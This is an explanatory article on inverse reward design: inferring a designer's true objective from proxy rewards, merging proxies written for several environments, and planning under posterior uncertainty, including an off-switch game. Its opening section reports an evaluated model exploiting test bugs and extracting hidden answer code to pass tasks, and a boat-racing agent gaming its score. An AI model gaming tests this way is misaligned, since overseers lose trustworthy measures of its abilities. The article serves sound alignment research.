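# Combining several imperfect reward functions into a posterior over the true objective

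## Why treat a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a score to what a machine does. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use reward functions to state goals, and an optimisation algorithm then searches for the behaviour with the highest score. The written function often differs from what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the function as evidence about the goal rather than as its definition. The method uses Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to produce a probability distribution over the goals the designer may have had in mind. If a designer writes several reward functions, each is a piece of evidence, and the same rule can combine them.

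When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to pass some of METR's software tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. METR wanted to find out whether the model could do the work, but the written objective was only to pass the tests.

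Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an older example of the same form, a boat-racing video game in which the designers rewarded the game's score. The trained program steered the boat in circles, in the wrong direction, to collect an item that raised the score instead of racing. Hadfield-Menell expects better optimisation to make this kind of failure worse, because a more capable system exploits the gap between the stated and the intended goal more effectively, and people will use it where mistakes do more harm. Designers still write reward functions because the alternative is to program the behaviour directly, and hardly anyone can write by hand the commands that take a robot through a cluttered room.

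### The basic terms

For example, a grocer might send orders across a park in a small self-driving cart. The park, the cart's possible moves and how each move changes its position make up the *environment*, which is a decision problem without its reward. Adding a reward turns it into a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

A *feature* is a measured property of a state or route, such as minutes of travel or minutes on the lawn. A *weight* is how much a feature counts toward the reward. A *linear reward* multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the grocer writes −1 for every minute of travel and a further −4 for every minute on the lawn. A trip of 5 minutes, 3 of them on the lawn, then scores −5 − 12 = −17. The totals 5 and 3 are the *feature counts* of that trip. When outcomes are random, the feature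 counts are expected totals. With w for the weights and φ for the feature counts, the reward is w·φ.

The cart can cross the park by the shortcut, which is the trip just described, or by the paved path, which takes 8 minutes, stays off the lawn and scores −8. *Optimal behaviour* is whatever earns the highest score, so under these weights the cart should take the path.

The weights −1 and −4 are a *proxy reward*, the reward function that the designer writes down. The *true objective* expresses what the grocer wants, including things that never came up, such as keeping the cart off ice in January. The grocer knows it only implicitly, and the cart does not have it. The grocer wrote the proxy with the July park in mind, so that park is the *development environment*.

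A new employee who has never met the grocer might give even odds that the grocer cares about the lawn. Those odds are a *prior*. After seeing the −4, the employee will think it more likely that the grocer cares, and the revised odds are a *posterior*.

The linear form limits the inference to objectives that some weighting of the features can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that registers terrain as red, green and blue values. No weighted sum of these three values is likely to come close to a designer's preferences about grass and dirt, so the method cannot be expected to perform well there.

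### The reward design problem

The method inverts an earlier problem, that of choosing a good reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated it in evolutionary terms. They start from an agent, a set of reward functions it could have, a distribution of environments and a fitness function. The agent learns and acts in an environment under one of the reward functions, which produces a life history, and the fitness function gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness across the environments. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, put a human designer in the place of evolution:

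θ* = argmax over θ of E[ the designer's own average reward | the agent optimises R(·; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the reward that the designer gives the agent, and the average is taken over an indefinitely long life. The designer's own reward is fixed, and the designer chooses only θ, judging it by the agent's resulting behaviour.

The best reward function to give an agent can differ from the designer's own. Singh and colleagues found this in a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The search covered 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised the agent 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 for being hungry without thirst, so it penalised thirst even though thirst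 did not directly affect fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent gained little fitness.

Sorg and colleagues attribute such results to the agent's limits. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or has a faulty model of its environment, can serve its designer better with a reward function that differs from the designer's own.

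A written reward may depart from the true objective for good reasons, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are concerned with bad ones. In their version, the designer is the one with limits, who tries to solve the reward design problem and gets it approximately right. In both cases, the designer picks a proxy because of the behaviour it leads to, not because it resembles the true objective. This link between proxy and behaviour makes it possible to infer the true objective from the proxy.

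### From the proxy back to the objective

On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a company that wants to build tidying robots for people's homes. It fits out a giant warehouse with mock living rooms and hires roboticists, who adjust the reward function until the robot behaves well there. The company then sends the robot into real houses. It can reasonably claim only that the reward function produces good behaviour in the warehouse.

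Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn that claim into an assumption about probabilities. A proxy is probable to the extent that the behaviour it produces in its development environment scores well on the true objective. Written out, this is the *observation model*:

P(proxy | w, E) ∝ exp( β · w·φ(proxy, E) )

The left-hand side is the probability that a designer whose true weights are w writes this proxy with environment E in view. On the right, φ(proxy, E) is the feature counts of the machine's behaviour when it optimises the proxy in E, which are found by solving a planning problem. Multiplying them by w gives the score of that behaviour on the *true* objective. The proxy's own weights affect the probability only through the behaviour they cause. Because of the exponential, a proxy whose behaviour scores one point higher is e^β times as probable. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the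 right-hand side must be divided by a total to give a probability.

The inference also needs a model of how the machine turns rewards into behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the designer expects a nearly optimal planner, which picks better routes with exponentially higher probability. Hadfield-Menell later noted that any other mapping from rewards to behaviour could be used instead. That presumably includes one with the limits that Sorg and colleagues studied. For the grocer's cart, the simplest assumption is that it always takes the best route.

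Now suppose the grocer could have written a lawn weight of 0, −2 or −4. We compare two hypotheses about the true objective, one in which the grocer minds about the lawn and the true weight is −2, and one in which the grocer doesn't mind and the true weight is 0. Each minute of travel subtracts one point in every case, and β is 1.

| Lawn weight in the proxy | Route the cart takes | True score if the grocer minds | True score if not | Probability of writing it if the grocer minds | Probability if not |
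|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | shortcut | −11 | −5 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| −2 | path | −8 | −8 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| −4 | path | −8 | −8 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

The grocer wrote −4. Someone who minds would write this with probability 0.49, compared with 0.05 for someone who doesn't. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the grocer minds is about 0.92. The true weight is −2, but the overstatement makes no difference because the cart takes the path with either weight.

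### What beta does

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably designers pick proxies that lead to good behaviour. At β = 0, the designer picks each of the three proxies with probability one third under both hypotheses, so the posterior equals the prior. The posterior for the lawn-minding grocer rises only to 0.55 at β = 0.1, but exceeds 0.999 at β = 3. As β grows without limit, only proxies that lead to the best possible behaviour keep any probability.

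A large β therefore assumes that the designer is highly competent, and the inference can go badly wrong if that is false. If the grocer had not cared about the lawn and had typed −4 by mistake, β = 3 would have put nearly all the probability on the wrong objective. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every true weight has the same effect as doubling β.

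The formula also assumes a simple model of error, in which designers make serious mistakes less often than minor ones and aren't biased toward any particular kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and leave systematically biased errors to future work.

### Why the likelihood needs a total

In the table, the path scores −8 whether or not the grocer minds about the lawn. An inference that compared the raw values of exp(β · w·φ) would find them equal and learn nothing from the proxy. The information comes from the alternatives. A grocer with no concern for the lawn could have had a score of −5 by writing 0, so −4 would have been a poor choice; a grocer who minds had nothing better available. Dividing by a total over all the proxies the designer could have written brings this comparison in:

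P(w | proxy, E) ∝ P(w) · exp( β · w·φ(proxy, E) ) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp( β · w·φ(p, E) ) over every possible proxy p, or an integral if the proxies form a continuum. It is hard to compute because each term requires solving a separate planning problem.

Without Z(w), the inference would also favour objectives that give high reward to every behaviour. For example, a candidate objective might add 10 points for every completed delivery, whatever the route. At β = 1, its raw value would be e^10, or about 22,000, times that of the same objective without the bonus, although the same route is best under both. Dividing by Z(w) cancels this factor, which appears in every term of the sum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that shifting all the features in the development environment by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged.

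They compare this to how people understand language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener weighs the sentence against others the speaker could have used, and Z(w) accounts for alternative proxies in the same way.

The comparison depends on which alternative proxies the analyst lists. Suppose the list had twenty proxies that lead to the path, instead of the two in the table, and still only one that leads to the shortcut. The posterior probability that the grocer minds would then fall from 0.92 to about two thirds, because most of the proxies the grocer could have written would have sent the cart down the path anyway, so a proxy that does so is weaker evidence. Two analysts who agree about the proxy, the park and β can therefore reach different posteriors if they list different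 alternatives.

### Features that the development environment lacks

The park has no ice in July, so every route has an ice count of zero. The ice weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), and the proxy has the same probability whatever the ice weight is. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior over the ice weight is the same as the prior.

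Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, so her reward function does not penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava. Under inverse reward design, a reward function that heavily penalises lava is as good a candidate for the true objective as the one Alice wrote, because both would have produced the same behaviour on her lava-free test ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a simulated world called Lavaland. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell explained that no value for lava would have changed what the robot did during development, so there is no reason to expect that the designer thought hard about that value.

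A feature can also be present and still reveal little. If every route across the park contained exactly two minutes of gravel, the gravel weight would cancel out, as the delivery bonus did. If the lawn were the only wet part of the park, lawn minutes and wet minutes would always be equal. Only the sum of their weights would affect the behaviour, so the proxy could not show which of them the grocer dislikes. The boat race went wrong in a similar way, because points and winning may go together while the designers are choosing a reward and diverge later.

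Suppose Alice *had* thought of lava and written −100 for it, although her test ground contained none. A human reader would surely take the −100 as deliberate, but the observation model discards it just as it discards an accidental zero, since neither affects behaviour in development. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell advised designers who notice that the test setting lacks something important to add it to the development environment. With a patch of lava in the way, the −100 would change the robot's route and so count as evidence. Hadfield-Menell also conceded that the model leaves out potentially a lot of information, because designers tend to pick test settings that show what they care about.

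Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a broader worry about predictability, which seems desirable in a powerful system. He finds the text editor Emacs, which does exactly what he types, much easier to predict than Google's search engine, which guesses what he meant. Hadfield-Menell replied that for complex AI systems, predictable often means predictably bad. That is a fair answer in the lava example, but the worry remains because the posterior depends on a prior, a β and a list of possible proxies, none of which appear in the reward function that the designer can read and check.

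### Inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, an older method, infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In the common Bayesian form, a person with true weights w takes an action in a given state with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the expected total reward from that action if all later choices are optimal. The person acts at random when β = 0 and approaches perfect choice as β grows. This model closely resembles the observation model above, but inverse reward design uses a reward function as evidence instead of a list of actions, and the alternatives in its normalising total are other reward functions rather than other actions.

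A written reward function is useful evidence in practice because people often cannot demonstrate what they want. For example, nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motors directly. Hadfield-Menell gives a more formal example with three actions whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action never scores higher than both of the others, so a robot that infers an objective from a person's choices and then optimises it has no reason to carry out the middle action when the person picks it. A proxy reward function avoids this problem because the robot can always compute a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy.

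Demonstrations also show what is good for the person who gives them. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot that watches someone's morning routine, infers the reward and naively optimises it for itself, so it washes its own face and tries to drink the coffee. A designer, by contrast, writes a proxy reward with the machine's behaviour in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the posterior by replacing the total over proxies with a total over all the routes the machine could take, raised to the power β. The result is the posterior that inverse reinforcement learning would give if the machine had received β demonstrations, each with the feature counts φ(proxy, E). A designer with a better record has a higher β, and so counts as having given more demonstrations. The machine generates the demonstrations itself by optimising the proxy in the development environment, so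 the grocer doesn't have to provide them by driving the cart.

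## How are rewards written for different environments merged into one posterior?

A robot arm in a home has to avoid furniture, stay farther from fragile objects and keep a comfortable distance from people, especially their heads. Engineers usually tune one reward function against a set of example rooms, and a change that corrects the behaviour in one room often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment and use Bayesian inference to merge them. This is *independent reward design*, while the usual practice of writing one proxy for all the environments is *joint reward design*. In their user studies, independent design took less time and led to better behaviour in new environments than joint design.

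The proxies will often disagree, but they can still be merged, because each one only has to produce good behaviour in its own environment, and very different weights can do that.

### From the chain rule to a product

Call the proxies p1 to pN and their environments E1 to EN. Bayes' rule and the chain rule of probability give

P(w | p1, …, pN) ∝ P(w) · P(p1 | w, E1) · P(p2 | w, p1, E2) · … · P(pN | w, p1, …, pN−1, EN)

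Each factor after the prior is the probability of one proxy, given the true weights w, the environment the designer was considering, and the earlier proxies. (The chain rule works in any order, and Ratner and colleagues number theirs in reverse.) This form already simplifies by leaving later environments out of each factor, since a designer who had looked ahead to E2 might have written p1 differently.

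To use the formula as it stands, an analyst would need a model of how designers reuse their own earlier work. Ratner and colleagues avoid this by assuming *conditional independence*: given the true weights, the designer writes each proxy from its own environment alone. The earlier proxies then drop out of every factor:

P(w | p1, …, pN) ∝ P(w) · ∏ P(pi | w, Ei) = P(w) · ∏ exp( β · w·φ(pi, Ei) ) / Zi(w)

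The right-hand side applies the single-proxy observation model to each environment. Zi(w) sums over every proxy the designer could have written for Ei.

The assumption allows the proxies to resemble one another, as they should if one person wrote them all with one goal, provided the resemblance comes from that goal. A designer who copies the first proxy into the second environment violates the assumption, and the product of the likelihoods then counts one decision twice.

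Because the posterior is a product, the designer can add environments one at a time. The posterior after the first proxy becomes the prior for the second, and the order does not affect the result.

### A worked example with grass and gravel

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step. It also loses either 0 or 3 more points for each grass cell it crosses, and either 0 or 3 more for each gravel cell. This gives four possible objectives, all equally likely beforehand. The designer can write any of the same four as a proxy. In environment A, the robot can reach its goal in 4 steps, 2 of them on grass, or in 6 steps that avoid both grass and gravel. Environment B is the same, with gravel in place of grass. The designer writes a proxy for A that penalizes grass by 3 and gravel by 0, and a proxy for B that penalizes grass by 0 and gravel by 3.

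Under the proxy for A, the short route across the grass loses 4 + 6 = 10 points and the route around it loses 6, so the robot goes around. Two of the four possible proxies lead to this route, and the other two lead to the route across the grass. With β = 0.5, the calculation for A is as follows.

| True cost of grass | True score, short route | True score, clean route | Probability of writing (grass 3, gravel 0) |
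|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −10 | −6 | e^−3 / (2e^−3 + 2e^−5) = 0.44 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 | e^−3 / (2e^−3 + 2e^−2) = 0.13 |

The proxy reward written for environment A is about 3.28 times as probable if the true reward penalizes grass as if it doesn't. Environment A has no gravel, so the designer's 0 for gravel is no evidence that the true reward doesn't penalize it. The proxy for environment B gives the same ratio for gravel and no evidence about grass. The posterior combines the two proxies by multiplying their likelihoods.

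| True objective | Relative likelihood | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both costly | 3.28 × 3.28 ≈ 10.7 | 0.59 |
| Only grass costly | 3.28 | 0.18 |
| Only gravel costly | 3.28 | 0.18 |
| Neither costly | 1 | 0.05 |

The most probable objective penalizes both terrains, although the designer never wrote a reward that does. The true objective penalizes each terrain with probability 0.77, so the posterior mean penalty is about 2.3 points for each. At β = 1, the probability that it penalizes both rises to about 0.80.

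Averaging the two proxies gives 1.5 for each terrain, which is low enough to change the robot's route in some third environments. The average treats each 0 as evidence that the terrain carries no penalty. That would be reasonable if designers wrote down the true penalties with random errors that didn't depend on the environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the proxy as independent of the environment given the true reward. In inverse reward design, the proxy depends on the environment, so the inference can ignore the two zeros.

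### How a single joint proxy differs

Ratner and colleagues also apply the inference to joint reward design, so that they can compare the two ways of writing rewards on equal terms. The designer now writes one proxy p and uses it everywhere, which gives the likelihood

P(p | w, E1, …, EN) ∝ ∏ exp( β · w·φ(p, Ei) )

Independent and joint design also differ in the alternatives available to the designer. In independent design, the designer could have chosen any proxy for each environment separately, so the formula has one total per environment. In joint design, the designer could only have replaced p in every environment at once, so the formula has a single total, to which each alternative proxy contributes according to its combined score across all the environments.

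In the grass-and-gravel case, a designer who writes one joint reward (grass 3, gravel 3) produces the same posterior as the two separate proxies. Splitting the task adds no information here, so any advantage must come from the designer having to think about only one terrain at a time when writing each proxy.

Suppose, however, that the joint designer had written (grass 3, gravel 0) for both environments. The robot would then cross the gravel in B, which is a poor choice if the true reward penalizes gravel, so the probability of a gravel penalty would fall from 0.50 to 0.14. The same proxy written for A alone would leave it at 0.50. The inference therefore requires a record of which environments the designer considered, and a mistake in that record can do as much damage as a mistake in the weights.

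### Computing the posterior

With four possible proxies, the totals are easy to work out by hand. Real weights are usually continuous, so Zi(w) becomes an integral, and there are too many candidate objectives to list. Ratner and colleagues therefore draw samples from the posterior with the *Metropolis algorithm*, which starts from one candidate w and proposes another, w′. If w′ has the higher posterior probability, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the posterior probability of w′ to that of w. In the example, it always accepts a move from "only grass costly" to "both costly", and accepts the reverse move about 31% of the time. Over a long run, it visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited weights estimates the posterior mean.

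The algorithm uses only ratios, so any constant that is the same for every candidate cancels, but Z1(w) to ZN(w) remain because they change with w. Statisticians call such a distribution *doubly intractable* because the posterior and the likelihood each contain an unknown normalising sum. Computing each term of the likelihood's sum also requires solving a planning problem.

Ratner and colleagues estimate the inner total by sampling. They draw m random proxies q1 to qm, with every weight between 0 and 1, find the best trajectory for each, and average:

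Ẑi(w) = (1/m) · Σ exp( β · w·φ(qj, Ei) )

The trajectories depend on the sampled proxies but not on w, so a program can plan them once for each environment and reuse them for every candidate objective.

A small sample can miss the alternatives that matter. Suppose it contained only two proxies for environment A, and both penalized grass. The total for a designer who doesn't mind grass would then leave out the short route, which is that designer's best option. The written proxy would look equally probable under both hypotheses, giving a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 3.28. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add the candidate w itself to the sampled proxies. Doing so raises the ratio to about 1.6 here, but it requires solving a new planning problem in every environment for each candidate.

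The other approximation, borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning, replaces the total over proxies with a total over routes. With several proxies, this is equivalent to having β demonstrations in each environment, so β = 0.5 gives half a demonstration in A and half in B. The likelihood ratio for each terrain is then 2.87, so each is costly with probability 0.74 rather than 0.77. The approximation changes the result little here, but it might change it more in larger problems. In a small grid world, a program can total the routes in one sweep through the states, which takes about as much work as planning. For a robot arm with continuous movements, even this total is hard to compute.

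The table compares the costs. Its last column assumes 5 environments, 1,000 sampled proxies and 10,000 candidate objectives.

| Step | Planning problems | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Find the behaviour for the written proxies | N | 5 |
| Exact total over K possible proxies | K · N | 8 in the grass-and-gravel case |
| Sampled total, with one fixed sample | m · N | 5,000 |
| Add each candidate to its own total | N per candidate | 50,000 |
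| Total over routes instead | one sweep per environment and candidate | 50,000 sweeps |
| Metropolis comparisons | none | 0 |

Drawing a fresh sample of proxies for every candidate would require solving 50 million planning problems. Reusing one sample requires far less computation, but running the Metropolis algorithm longer doesn't remove the error from that sample. A joint proxy doesn't reduce the computation at this stage, because each sampled alternative still needs a plan in every environment.

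### What another environment adds

Ratner and colleagues describe the information in an environment by its *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function whose best trajectory in that environment matches the desired one within some tolerance. In grid worlds, they require an exact match.

Now let the penalties per cell for grass and gravel be any non-negative numbers. The clean route in A is best whenever the grass penalty exceeds 1, whatever the gravel penalty. In B, the gravel penalty must exceed 1. The objectives that fit both proxies lie in the *intersection* of these sets, where both penalties exceed 1. As β grows without limit, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to this intersection, ignoring ties.

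Another environment helps if it shrinks the intersection. Suppose environment C has a 4-step route that crosses one grass cell and a 6-step route that avoids grass. If the designer's proxy sends the robot around the grass, the true penalty for a grass cell must exceed 2. Environment D is the same except that the clean route takes 8 steps. If the proxy for D sends the robot across the grass, the penalty must be below 4. Together, C and D place the penalty between 2 and 4, even if neither proxy contains a number in that range.

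Adding another copy of environment A doesn't change the intersection. With a finite β, a second proxy for A changes the posterior because the result is then less likely to be an accident. It also favours higher penalties for grass, since the model assumes that designers make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more reward. But this information comes entirely from the assumed pattern of errors and is only as good as β. More copies of A also provide no information about gravel.

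Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same intersections to infer rewards from behaviour. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y along the way. We can't tell which is true however long we watch the agent in this maze. Moving the walls can reveal the answer, because an agent that values y will go there when x is far enough away. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental*. In their simulations on 10-by-10 grids, where the highest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze had an error above 5 for at least one square.

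If the experimenter can choose any environment, Amin and Singh need only on the order of log(d/ε) environments for d states and a permitted error of ε. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between two states at a time. For each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds at which the agent is indifferent show where that state lies between the worst and the best. One environment can test many states at once. As Amin and Singh acknowledge, few robot designers can choose environments this freely, since a real environment such as a kitchen can't be given arbitrary laws of motion.

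### What no number of similar environments can settle

No experiment can remove all ambiguity about the true reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change what an optimal agent does. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *representational* and regard it as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, so no experiment can exclude it from the intersection. But the Bayesian posterior can make it improbable, because a designer with that reward would have no preferences and would pick proxies at random.

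More serious gaps remain when the available environments are too alike. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that choose better actions more often but not always, so that the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even when these frequencies are fully known, one environment leaves one free number per state in the reward, so two environments with S states each give 2S unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined, up to a constant, exactly when a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities has rank 2S − 1, meaning that the environments supply 2S − 1 independent equations. All 100 randomly generated cases, with 18 states each, reached the required rank of 35.

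Some environments fail this test however many of them there are. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens when the state includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does or where it is, such as the weather. A bonus for every windy minute adds the same expected amount to every plan, so it does not change behaviour. The remaining uncertainty about the reward is often harmless. In a windy grid world with 400 states, four environments with different winds gave as much information about the reward as any larger number could, but did not fully determine it. The learner could still find the best behaviour under winds it had never seen. The uncertainty would matter if the robot could later affect the wind, for example by closing a window.

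Assuming a linear reward can close such gaps, because it leaves fewer unknowns. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), the same two environments determined all three weights exactly. The grass-and-gravel example relies on the same kind of assumption, since it allows penalties only for steps, grass and gravel.

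A rank test gives only a yes or no, and passing it guarantees little when the evidence is imperfect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states and two actions. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in the other a single action has a very slight effect. The pair passes the test, yet a reward with the opposite sign of the true one fits the behaviour in both almost perfectly, because the agent can barely influence what happens. In a third environment, where actions matter, this reversed reward leads to very poor behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are and prove guarantees for those that differ enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that,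 for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned in a single environment need not have the right optimal policies under different dynamics, however small the difference.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) splits the loss in a new environment into two parts, assuming linear rewards. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from combinations of reward weights that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it. When the ten training environments all carried the same information, using all ten was no better than using one. When the ten differed evenly, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.18 after 100 demonstrations in a single environment, but 0.03 when the learner cycled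 through all ten. With an uneven mixture, cycling reduced the loss only from 0.24 to 0.20.

These results concern observed behaviour rather than written rewards, and many assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy. A designer who writes a proxy may have checked only one route through the room. The theorems are therefore a better guide to how far several proxies could narrow down the true objective at best than to how far five of them will in practice.

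### Adding demonstrations and corrections

The product can include other evidence besides proxies. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that demonstrations, comparisons and even pushing a robot away or switching it off can all be interpreted as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, in light of the reward they want. In the linear setting, a choice c from a set of options C can contribute a factor much like that of a proxy:

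P(c | w) = exp( β · w·φ(c) ) / Σ exp( β · w·φ(c′) ), with the sum over every c′ in C

For a demonstration, the options are the routes the person could have taken. For a correction, they might be the route the robot started on and the one the person pushed it onto. Suppose the robot sets off across the grass in environment A, and the designer pushes it onto the clean route. With β again at 0.5, the probability of this push is 0.88 if the true reward penalizes grass and 0.27 if it doesn't. The ratio is 3.28, the same as for the written proxy, so the push raises the probability that the true reward penalizes grass from 0.77 to 0.91.

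The two match because the choice is between the same two routes. In general, each kind of evidence needs its own β and its own set of options, and the options may be hard to list. Someone who pushes a robot arm away may want it on a particular path, or may just want it somewhere else. The new factors also need the conditional independence assumption, which fails if the designer pushes the robot only to make it follow a proxy they wrote earlier.

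### Related work from 2025 and 2026

The recent work closest to this method either uses different evidence or does not compute a posterior, and does not change the product of proxy likelihoods. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over a large language model's reward from its answers to a set of prompts. The evidence therefore consists of comparisons between answers, where the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference in reward. The posterior cannot be computed exactly, so the method approximates it with a simpler distribution instead of drawing Metropolis samples. A wide posterior indicates that many rewards would explain the same answers.

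Other researchers have automated reward writing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model proposes reward functions, a learning algorithm trains a robot on them, and the language model revises the rewards based on the results. In this literature, IRD stands for *iterative* reward design, not inverse reward design. One such method, Eureka, generated eight reward functions for a simulated button-pressing task. The robot trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the robot trained on the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best one and had the language model improve it. This loop searches for a reward that scores well and does not estimate what the designer meant.

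Such a loop nevertheless records which alternatives were available and how each of them behaved, which the inference has to guess when a person writes the reward. A list of eight tested candidates could replace the sampled proxies in Zi(w). But the resulting posterior would describe the objective behind the selection score, and that score may itself be a poor proxy. In the same study, a simulated care robot earned a high score for scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

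## How should a planner act when it has only a posterior over the objective?

A posterior gives a probability to every candidate objective, but a robot has to pick one route. The standard rule is to pick the route with the highest expected reward. With a linear reward, this rule becomes very simple, because the feature counts of a route don't depend on which weights are the true ones:

E[ w·φ(ξ) ] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

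Here ξ is a route, and the expectation is over the posterior. The robot can replace the posterior with its mean, which is a single reward function, and plan as usual. In the grass-and-gravel example, the mean penalty was about 2.3 points per cell for each terrain. A robot that maximises expected reward behaves as if each penalty were known to be 2.3, and it would behave the same way if each penalty were equally likely to be 0 or 4.6.

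Planning with the posterior mean reward is convenient because any existing planner will do. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it ignores the uncertainty in the posterior. This matters most for features that the development environment lacked, such as lava, because the inference leaves the prior over their weights unchanged. If that prior is symmetric around zero, the mean lava weight is zero and the robot drives through lava as if it were harmless.

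### When the spread matters anyway

The spread of the posterior affects an expected-reward planner that can learn more before it commits to an action. Hadfield-Menell shows this with a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth θ to the person. The person knows θ, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, which yields θ, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

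Suppose an action's value, θ, is equally likely to be 4 or −2. If the robot acts at once, it gets 1 on average. If it waits for a person who chooses correctly, it gets 2 on average, because the person allows the action when it is worth 4 and stops it, for a value of 0, when it is worth −2. If θ were certain to be 1, the mean would be the same, but waiting would have no advantage over acting. Hadfield-Menell proves that if the person chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks θ could be either positive or negative.

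People also make mistakes. Suppose the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^−βθ), with β = 1. Waiting then yields about 1.84 in the uncertain case, which is still better than acting at once. In the certain case it yields only 0.73, so the robot should go ahead without asking. If the robot's belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

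Δ = σ² · E[π′(θ)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π′(θ) is the rate at which the probability of permission rises with θ, and a correction is a case in which the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. More variance makes waiting more attractive, provided that the person's decisions follow θ at all. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

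### Planning for the worst sample

A robot with nobody to ask needs another way to take the spread into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights w1 to wk from the posterior and choose the route that does best under its own worst sample:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of wi·φ(ξ) ]

They also try a version that takes the minimum separately at every step, where st is the state at step t:

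ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σt [ min over i of wi·φ(st) ]

Suppose the robot has two samples from the grass-and-gravel posterior, one that penalizes only grass and one that penalizes only gravel. Each step loses 1 point, and each penalized cell loses 3 more. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one cell of each terrain, while a clean route takes 8 steps and crosses neither. Under either sample, the short route loses 4 + 3 = 7 points and the clean route loses 8, so the whole-route rule selects the short route. The per-step rule takes the grass penalty from one sample and the gravel penalty from the other, so the short route loses 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and the robot takes the clean route. The per-step rule is always at least as pessimistic about a route as the whole-route rule, because it can use a different sample at each step.

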